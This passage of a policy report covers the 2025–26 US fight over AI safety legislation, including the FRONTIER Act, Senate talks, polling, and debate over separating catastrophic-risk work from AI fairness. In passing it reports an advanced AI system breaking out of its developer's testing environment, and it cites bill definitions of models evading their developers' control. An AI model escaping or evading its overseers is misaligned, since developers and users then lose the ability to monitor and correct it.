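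Cruz had dismissed this part of catastrophic risk as theoretical in 2024, and Howard Lutnick had left it out of CAISI's mission. A year later Hawley was still pursuing the subject. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reported that he was investigating AI's "existential risk". He presented the bill as modest. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), he thought the administration was already doing some of this testing informally, and he wanted to "put a little more process around it".

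Hawley, a social conservative with no attachment to the fairness agenda, proposed stronger duties on AI companies than Biden had. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the "woke AI" charge turned Republicans against AI regulation altogether. Distrust of big technology companies, which led Cruz to oppose a testing institute, seems to have led Hawley to want compulsory tests.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft and the FRONTIER Act

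In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a nearly 300-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would subject developers of the most advanced models to federal rules much like those in California and New York and in a bill Illinois had just passed. In exchange, Congress would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

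The draft would also have written CAISI into law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft's sponsors took this part from the Future of AI Innovation Act, the successor to the bill Cruz opposed in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists other provisions on workforce development, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards.

Many advocates of AI safeguards rejected the trade. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it as written, and wanted narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan. In *The Flood*, an essay from that July, the policy writer Anton Leicht, who liked the draft, complained that the advertisements ignored what it would do for safety and linked preemption to civil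 rights violations, murders and school shootings.

Leicht traced this hostility to the alliance of child-safety groups, labour unions and populists that had joined to defend state laws and defeated the moratorium. By his account, it included people who in 2016 would have been on the floor of the Democratic convention and others who would have sat on the editorial board of the right-wing site Breitbart. The alliance's members had no reason to give up state laws in exchange for rules about bioweapons, and AI safety groups that wanted to keep them as allies could not easily accept the trade either. Leicht admits that the draft probably had no chance of passing that year anyway.

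On 23 July the sponsors narrowed the proposal by introducing the part about advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more members from each party. Representative Lori Trahan's office says the new bill overrides state law only on the catastrophic-risk issues it regulates, and that this change won the support of the consumer group Public Knowledge, a previous critic. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, states could still protect minors, enforce general laws and regulate how businesses use AI.

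The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
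- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This definition is almost word for word the central one in California's SB 53. The House bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order. In October 2025 Sacks had accused Anthropic of bringing in "Woke AI" through Democratic states, possibly with SB 53 in mind. Three House Republicans backed the House bill nine months later.

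The definition, which excludes bias, may also have made the bill easier for Republicans to support. Fifty deaths is the scale of a bad industrial accident, so a legislator could vote for the bill without believing that AI might end humanity.

The duties increase with a company's size. A developer that spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years and had more than $50 million in revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it did. A developer with $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue would also need assessments by an organisation that the Commerce Department had licensed as independent of the industry. The assessors would judge whether the company had reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it.

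The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An initial order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals, and a company that disobeyed could be fined $10 million a day. No other official, including President Trump, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. Companies had a reason to welcome this limit after the improvised controls on Anthropic's models in June.

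*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) gives the Republican sponsors' reasons for supporting the bill. Obernolte wanted clear rules that would not undermine innovation. Scott Franklin of Florida stressed that start-ups would not be subject to the requirements. Erin Houchin of Indiana pointed out that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. The three were answering concerns about deregulation, regulatory capture and whether the danger is real, and did not feel they had to promise that the bill wasn't "woke".

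The treatment of state laws had by now changed a good deal:

| Federal proposal or action | Colorado's discrimination law | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moratorium, defeated July 2025 | Would have discouraged enforcement | Would have discouraged their passage |
| Trump's order, December 2025 | Criticised by name for forcing "false" results | Not named, but open to challenge as "onerous" |
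| White House framework, March 2026 | Partly exposed, through its duties on developers | Directly exposed, as regulation of AI development |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Duties on developers possibly overridden | Probably overridden, with similar federal rules in their place |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Mostly left alone | Largely overridden, with federal rules in their place |

A federal bill limited to catastrophic risk overrides state laws on catastrophic risk but leaves state fairness laws in place, because it overrides only the laws it replaces. Separating the two concerns therefore has a disadvantage unrelated to the "woke AI" charge. People who care only about catastrophe give up the state rules on it, so they have to be confident that the federal rules are at least as strong.

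### The Thune–Klobuchar plan

John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, negotiated a separate plan in 2026 with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They had not published a text by mid-September, so its contents are known only from aides and lobbyists. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care" to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

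Three days later, Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, added that the plan would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products. Nobody had settled what "reasonable" would mean. The plan would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

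Cruz, the third negotiator, wrote on X that he was working with Thune and Klobuchar to "address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", two years after trying to remove the testing institute from a much milder bill. He may have changed his mind after AI agents broke into outside systems that summer, or he may have joined the talks to keep the bill weak and secure preemption. He did not mention loss of control, which suggests that his view of that danger had changed less. Whatever his motive, he is unlikely to have joined the talks publicly if he thought Republican voters saw all work on catastrophic risk as a progressive cause.

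### What stopped the bills

Republican leaders were unenthusiastic that September. Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the companies' warnings about AI wiping out humanity were overstated. He said the companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on development would hand America's lead to China. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, saw no proposal ready for a vote. Tillis rejected Trump's description of the danger as a "hoax", but wanted industry to write the first rules. Roll Call reported that Republican senators had barely discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch that week.

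Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan and a Trump ally, went furthest in supporting limits on AI. Dario Amodei's latest warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development". Rogers was running in a swing state, so he presumably didn't expect to lose many Republican votes over the position. In the House, the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran and the California Democrat Ted Lieu had a bill that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

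Some of the resistance came from Democrats. Cantwell opposed a light-touch approach and refused to override state laws if the federal standard was too weak. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter to Senate leaders with similar demands. The signers wanted binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They included the Institute for Family Studies, a socially conservative research group, and left-leaning organisations such as Public Citizen and Common Cause. The letter is mostly about catastrophic risk from advanced AI. It briefly mentions whistleblowers and children's use of chatbots, and does not mention discrimination.

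By 29 September the Senate talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the election on 3 November. The House planned to sit for only one week before then. In the public arguments over these bills, hesitant Republicans cited China, self-regulation and the legislative calendar. The complaint about "woke AI", prominent in the fight over US AISI two years earlier, had almost disappeared.

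None of the three measures had become law when Democrats won both houses of Congress in November:

- **Hawley–Blumenthal:** introduced in the Senate, with no floor vote.
- **Thune–Klobuchar:** a negotiation that had stalled before the election.
- **Obernolte–Trahan:** the FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and others on the day of its introduction, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending there in September.

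Bills expire when a Congress ends, so once the new Congress meets in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not become law. Thune will then lose control of the Senate's agenda, and Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee. Democrats will still need some Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate. They will also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

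### Republican voters

Republican voters seem to have been less hostile to AI rules than the White House was. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology think tank, surveyed 3,128 American adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025. About 80%, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans, said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, rather than develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules.

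The question used the phrase "AI safety", which NIST had deleted from its consortium's agreement weeks earlier. If two years of complaints had taught ordinary Republicans that "AI safety" meant progressive censorship, far fewer of them would probably have chosen it. However, some may have chosen it because of the mention of data security.

A December 2025 Searchlight Institute poll, which Lau and colleagues summarise, found similar views among the public as a whole. 67% of respondents worried more that the government would do too little about AI's harms, while 12% worried more that it would do too much and stifle progress. They were most concerned about lost jobs, privacy and misinformation.

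Neither poll separates concern about bias from concern about catastrophe. A Republican who wants safety rules might be thinking of bioweapons or of a child talking to a chatbot. To compare the two concerns by party, a pollster would have to ask the same people, in matching words, how worried they were about AI treating people unfairly by race or sex and about AI causing mass deaths. The polls make it unlikely that the backlash had turned most Republicans against AI rules, but they don't show which rules Republicans had in mind.

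### Public First Action's campaign

Some advocates were willing to spend heavily to win over conservative voters. In late 2025 two former members of Congress, Utah Republican Chris Stewart and Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson, announced the group Public First and a super PAC for each party. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it operates independently of candidates.) They hoped to raise $50 million for candidates who favoured stronger oversight of AI. Leading the Future, a pro-industry super PAC, already had more than $100 million in backing.

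In July 2026 the nonprofit Public First Action announced a $15 million project to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The project is weak evidence of existing support, since the organisers evidently believed that they could persuade conservatives but had not yet persuaded enough of them.

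Anthropic had given Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, so a conservative who believed Sacks's theory of regulatory capture could also see the campaign as more proof of it. Leicht warned more generally that if a few closely connected groups spend most of the money for AI safety, opponents can easily campaign against all of them, and a candidate on the right may avoid donors with roots in the Democratic establishment. He wanted separate organisations that could speak to each political camp in its own terms.

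### What experiments have tested

Experiments can isolate the effect of what people read by keeping everything else the same. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published the best-known study in 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Depending on their group, participants read news headlines that warned of AI catastrophe, described AI's immediate harms or promoted its benefits. They then rated their concern about various risks.

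The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Every group worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe. This counts against the old complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from people already suffering. It fits the preliminary studies Häggström cited, in which attention to one concern did not reduce attention to the other.

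But Hoes and Gilardi tested only for distraction. A voter can worry about both dangers and still reject a bill on one of them because of what else is in it. No published experiment seems to have directly tested how voters respond when the two issues are combined.

A suitable experiment would not be difficult to design. Researchers would recruit Republicans and assign them at random to read one of four short descriptions:

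1. a bill requiring government tests of whether the largest AI models can help build biological weapons or escape human control
2. the same bill with added tests for discrimination by race and sex
3. the same bill with an addition of similar length and cost that has no political colour, such as tests of medical accuracy
4. the first bill again, with the information that the testing agency used to study discrimination and has stopped.

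Everyone would then say how much they supported the weapons and control tests alone, and then the bill as a whole. If people who read the second description oppose the bill but still support the weapons tests, they dislike only the part about discrimination. If they also turn against the weapons tests, linking the two concerns has damaged support for work on catastrophic risk itself. The third description would show whether people simply dislike longer bills. The fourth would show whether a bad reputation persists after the two concerns have been separated, as CAISI's supporters might fear.

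To measure how much the name matters, half of each group could read that the tests were for "AI safety" and the other half that they were for "AI security". The researchers would need about 1,500 Republicans for each of the four descriptions to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 60% to 55%. They should also run the experiment on Democrats, since adding the discrimination tests might win more support among them than it loses among Republicans.

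## What advocates concluded about joining or separating the causes

Nobody has tested whether keeping the two causes separate would have prevented the backlash, so advocates have drawn their conclusions from events, and they disagree. Some think people worried about catastrophic risk should have kept to that subject. Others blame the backlash on the policies those people asked for, on opponents who misdescribed them, or on Biden's decision to act by executive order.

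### One cause only

In 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted separate names for preventing extinction and for making banks' software fair. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay from July 2026, calls for much more restraint. It begins with a hypothetical astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and founds an institute to deflect it, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform. She may be right about zoning, but people will start to wonder how worried she is about the asteroid and will treat it as one more political cause.

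The author thinks AI safety must engage in politics, since nobody can regulate the world's richest companies without it, but should take only the political positions its goal requires. These include controls on computing power, licensing and treaties. The author calls opinions on immigration, feminism, the Middle East or housing in San Francisco "hobby politics", and argues that each makes the whole movement somewhat less credible to people who disagree. The author therefore wants safety organisations to take no position on other subjects, and people in public-facing jobs to keep their other causes to themselves. The author also wants the movement to deliberately look for champions on both the left and the right.

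AI bias isn't on the author's list of hobbies, and it is harder to classify than zoning because it often involves the same companies and models as catastrophic risk. But a rule on hiring software does nothing to prevent extinction, so by the author's test it would belong in a bill only if it won votes that the rest of the bill needed.

The essay's main evidence is climate change. Campaigners appealed to things almost everyone values, such as their children's future, and the issue still divided the parties. The essay first gives two reasons for this. Industries threatened by carbon taxes paid to make the subject look left-wing, and the remedies, such as regulation and international agreements, already appealed to the left. Activists then took up other causes, which persuaded wavering Republicans that climate policy came as a package with those causes. If the first two reasons were the main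 ones, activists who kept to climate would have met most of the same opposition. AI safety also has rich opponents and asks for regulation and treaties, so avoiding other causes might not help it much.

One commenter thought the comparison was also too simple because many right-wing movements have some environmental aims, and prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, are split about evenly over climate action.

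Another commenter answered that avoiding the left had itself done harm. The commenter argued that safety-minded people who lacked the left's suspicion of the profit motive joined AI companies to work on alignment and became "enablers", and that the companies went on to race each other and work with the US government. If these people had belonged to the left, the commenter said, they would have opposed the companies from outside. This is hard to test, because the companies might have hired other people and raced anyway. But the comment raises a risk the essay leaves out, that a movement that avoids the left will also miss what the left gets right.

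The author replied that most people at AI companies are apolitical and enjoy the work, and that much of the left considers AI a scam. Someone who thinks AI doesn't work has no reason to fear it will escape control. The author cited Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, which describes Bernie Sanders as an exception on the left and quotes the writer Cory Doctorow calling AI "just a word guessing program". The author also argued that Republicans held power and that some of them, such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, were worried about AI. The point about power is weaker now because the Democrats won Congress in November.

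### Whether a new name is enough

On 17 February 2025, three days after Britain renamed its institute, Leicht argued in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that the approach of 2023 had stopped working. In 2023 politicians had known that they didn't understand AI, and the experts who explained it to them could also warn them about its dangers. The best example was Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who hosted the first summit. By 2025 politicians thought they understood the subject, and a quick search could show them which side an expert had taken in earlier fights. Republicans would also notice that Democrats had wanted the same policy a year before.

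Leicht thought AI safety was "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation", but that Democrats hadn't adopted it firmly enough to pass safety rules whenever they won. Leicht noted that few Democrats had objected to Vance's speech in Paris or defended US AISI. Voters approved of safety rules when asked, but ranked other issues far above them.

He was writing less than a month after Trump took office, when Democrats had much else to object to. Later evidence partly supports him. When Sanders called for a pause in AI development, likely Democratic presidential candidates avoided endorsing it, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her bill for a moratorium on data centres and wouldn't comment on halting the technology. Ro Khanna supported a pause on building data centres in three states. But a pause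 in AI development is far more drastic than anything in Biden's order, and other Democrats, including Amy Klobuchar and Lori Trahan, were working on bills about catastrophic risk that summer.

Leicht had little hope that renaming AI safety "AI security" would work. He imagined a head of AI safety returning to Congress as head of AI security, with the same warnings about open models and loss of control. Someone would ask what had changed, and "security sounds great to Republicans" would not be a good enough answer. He wrote that support from both parties "has to be bought", which meant giving up some policies, and he saw little discussion of which ones. Advocates had already tried adding secure data centres and tough export controls to their existing proposals, without success.

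*AI Safety Policy Won't Go On Like This*, a response to Leicht, was much more favorable to new language. Its author, a self-described outsider, thought most people saw the movement as only about stopping AI from killing everyone, a very unattractive political message. New language might well help with people who have never heard the old arguments, even if it fools nobody in Congress.

The renamed institutes can't settle this dispute, because both governments dropped work on bias and changed the name at around the same time. If abandoning the fairness agenda did win Republican tolerance for weapons testing, the loss fell on others, not on the people who cared only about catastrophe and had little stake in that agenda.

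Leicht did not want everyone to move to the right. A week after the February essay, he published *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*. According to his index, *Political Strategy*, it argued that a more varied set of institutions and ideas could take more chances and be less vulnerable. By "unbundling" he meant dividing up the safety movement's own pitch, not separating catastrophic risk from bias.

In *The Real Sycophancy Problem* (May 2025), Leicht warned that courting Republicans could also backfire. Republican officials notice when a group that spent years asking for regulation starts calling its projects "America First". The group may fail to convince them and still look so right-wing that Democrats reject it too. He listed several subjects with no natural place in the administration's programme, including treaties with China, copyright and most work that touched on AI ethics. He advised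 groups working on these to keep their reputation as independent experts, or to help shape what Democrats would do next.

### How much of the blame belongs to opponents

David Krueger blames opponents more than Leicht does. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, he writes that the Trump administration and technology interests have exploited the confusion of "AI safety" with wokeness to dismiss widely held worries about unemployment, killer robots and human extinction. He also finds the confusion faintly comic. In his account, AI ethicists mistake safety people for accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, while accelerationists mistake safety people for ethicists, and safety people want to be friends with both.

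Krueger concedes that the charge had some basis, because reducing racial and gender bias was a major goal of early safety work on language models. He adds that later studies found models biased against conservatives, and he thinks this made bias a concern for both parties. Both parties may be concerned about political slant, but not necessarily about discrimination.

Krueger's diagnosis fits David Sacks's "woke" charge against Anthropic, if Sacks had California's SB 53 in mind. Advocates may still be called "woke" even if they leave fairness out of their bills.

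On the other hand, Kamala Harris and NIST had both made the connection openly, so opponents did not invent it. Without those statements, opponents would probably still have called AI safety left-wing, but they would have had less to quote. Krueger himself isn't sure how well the tactic has worked. The only effect he names is that some people now call the work "AI security".

### The executive order as the mistake

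Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, objected instead to how much authority over AI Biden had taken for himself, and didn't mention fairness. After the Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order, he called the promise an unsurprising response to this. R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order* quotes his view that the "massive 110-page executive order" (36 pages in the Federal Register) had quickly politicised the issue and "derailed the bipartisan momentum for legislative action". He thought the White House should have worked with Congress first.

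Cruz's proposals that month fit this explanation, since he wanted Congress to approve any major AI rule from the Commerce Department. But after Biden signed the order, four Republicans co-sponsored the bill to authorise US AISI, so the order had not ended cooperation between the parties. Biden's officials could also reply that Congress might never have acted. Three years after the order, Congress still hasn't required companies to report on their most powerful models.

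*The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024), an essay published between Trump's election and his inauguration, argued that the mistake was binding rules that came too early. Rules about future dangers impose burdens immediately, while any benefits come later. Advocates who had stressed AI-assisted bioweapons also lost credibility when evidence suggested that the current risk was limited.

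He thought alliances had also done damage. In Europe, safety advocates mainly wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose models. When the whole Act seemed likely to fail, they ended up defending it alongside civil society groups whose other demands industry and right-wing parties disliked. In California, an endorsement from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA made it easier for critics to portray supporters of SB 1047, a failed bill on severe risks from the largest models, as protecting their own jobs.

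Leicht preferred government testing institutes, which built expertise and met less resistance than regulation. He thought they became partisan mostly when governments tied them to more contentious policies, as with the US AI Safety Institute. Cruz's attempt to strike that institute from a bill suggests that even a body with no power over companies could attract opposition. Still, Leicht's preference has held up fairly well, since the institute survived Trump's return under other names and the reporting duty did not.

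### What separation costs

Most of this advice is meant to protect work on catastrophic risk. Separation looks worse to people who work on AI bias. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that Britain's change from "safety" to "security" removed civil society's concerns from the scope of its AI institute and made it harder for affected people to challenge the institute's work. The paper still rates the institute's accountability as adequate, because the institute publishes its evaluation reports and testing software.

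Fairness rules may also lose protection when they stand alone, and they are probably safest inside a law that both parties need to pass. The defence law of December 2025 requires intelligence agencies to track the fairness of their AI models, and a separate bill with the same requirement would probably have failed in that Congress. The fairness provisions in Biden's order lacked the protection of such a law.

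Researchers had less to lose from separating the causes because the two camps seldom worked together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* examined 6,442 conference papers published from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, who wrote the paper, stress that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of researchers lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety to ethics. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still about 53%, so most of this dependence is probably ordinary for a research network. About half of the researchers with two or more papers had published on both subjects, so the divide looks less complete than it does from the 83% figure alone.

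In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied how much 3,555 AI ethics and AI safety papers engaged with the other field's arguments. They used a language model to classify the papers and checked a sample themselves. They found no serious engagement in 95.4% of the papers. Only 59 papers substantially combined the two fields' problems. Thirty-two tried to discredit the other field, and ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to do so.

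Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that keeping AI safety and AI ethics apart can protect research funding from political polarisation. But they think it also preserves caricatures, such as the belief that everyone in safety cares mainly about the far future or that everyone in ethics denies what AI can do. They propose that the two fields work on shared problems without trying to merge their communities or moral outlooks. For example, both fields need better explanations of how models reach their answers and more reliable tests.

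Sharing research methods is probably the kind of bridging least exposed to politics, because it doesn't require a shared law or institute. It would be harder to keep out of politics if officials adopted the results. For example, Roytburg and Miller propose a benchmark that would test both whether users can get around a model's safeguards and whether the model treats groups equally. If NIST used it, federal safety tests would cover bias again.

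### Votes on the left

People worried about catastrophe could also lose support on the left. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that the cause will never match the industry's money and influence "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, fears extinction most but wants advocates to "run full speed ahead" towards people worried about their children or data centres. Akshyae Singh, who runs a fellowship for people making videos about AI safety, objects that a small, homogeneous group can't speak for people like his family in India.

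These advocates have some evidence that the cause is weak by itself. A 2025 poll cited by Transformer found that existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. A protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most. *AI Safety Needs a Different Kind of Movement* recommends approaching unions, churches and movements such as No Kings, which organises protests against Trump, to look for common ground in the fear of concentrated power.

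In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht argued against building a mass movement for AI safety. He thought the arguments about loss of control were too complicated to attract enough people, so organisers would have to draw on anger about jobs, the environment and technology companies, and those concerns could then take over. He named bias and discrimination among the worries that might catch on. He preferred narrow groups that each speak for particular people, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. He later saw a similar problem in the alliance that had defeated the moratorium on state AI laws.

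By the spring of 2026 some of this seemed to be happening. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez had focused on a bill to halt data centres, and Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* said the populist mood wasn't quite working out as traditional safety advocates had hoped.

Some critics of AI from the ethics side don't want the alliance. In their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) treated Sanders's panel on the existential threat from AI as part of his "descent into doomerism".

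The coalition that McCoy and Sherman describe is mostly about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, and discrimination by race or sex hardly comes up. Left-leaning groups such as Public Citizen also signed the September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, which didn't mention discrimination. So advocates may be able to win a good deal of support on the left without a fairness clause, though some Democrats could still make one a condition of their votes.

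### When a fairness clause helps: an invented example

Much of this disagreement depends on two quantities: the chance that a measure passes, and how long it would last. Multiplying them gives a rough value:

value = chance of adoption × expected years in force

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a bill would require government tests of whether the largest AI models can help someone build a biological weapon. Two years after it passes, a new government either repeals it or lets it run for a total of ten years. If the chance of repeal is 25%, the law's expected life is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 10 = 8 years. If the bill has a 30% chance of passing, it would produce an expected 0.30 × 8 = 2.4 years of testing.

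The sponsors now consider adding a clause that requires tests for discrimination.

| Version of the bill | Chance of adoption | Chance of repeal | Expected years in force | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons tests alone | 30% | 25% | 8.0 | 2.40 |
| Clause wins votes on the left, mild backlash | 40% | 35% | 7.2 | 2.88 |
| Clause wins votes on the left, strong backlash | 40% | 60% | 5.2 | 2.08 |
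| Clause loses votes on the right | 20% | 25% | 8.0 | 1.60 |

The clause helps if the backlash is mild, because the extra votes matter more than the law's shorter life, but it hurts if the backlash is strong. The two effects balance at a 50% chance of repeal, where the law's expected life falls to six years and 0.40 × 6 is again 2.4. If the sponsors need votes from the right, the clause hurts even though it doesn't make repeal more likely. The calculation leaves out reputation. A clause that turned one party against the whole subject would also make the next bill less likely to pass.

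These values count only weapons tests. If a fairness researcher values a year of discrimination tests half as much as a year of weapons tests, the bill with the clause is worth 2.08 × 1.5 = 3.12 to them even after a strong backlash, compared with 2.4 without the clause. An advocate who cares only about catastrophe should refuse the clause, so the two could disagree about the bill even if they agreed completely about the politics.

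The same method applies to Thierer's complaint. Biden's order was in force for just under 15 months, or about 1.2 years, and its adoption was certain once he decided to sign it. A law expected to last eight years would need only a 15% chance of passing to provide the same expected time in force. So if the order reduced the chance of such a law by more than 15 percentage points, it took away more expected years of policy than it added. Biden's advisers couldn't have known in 2023 how briefly the order would last, and nobody has measured how much it reduced the chance of a law.
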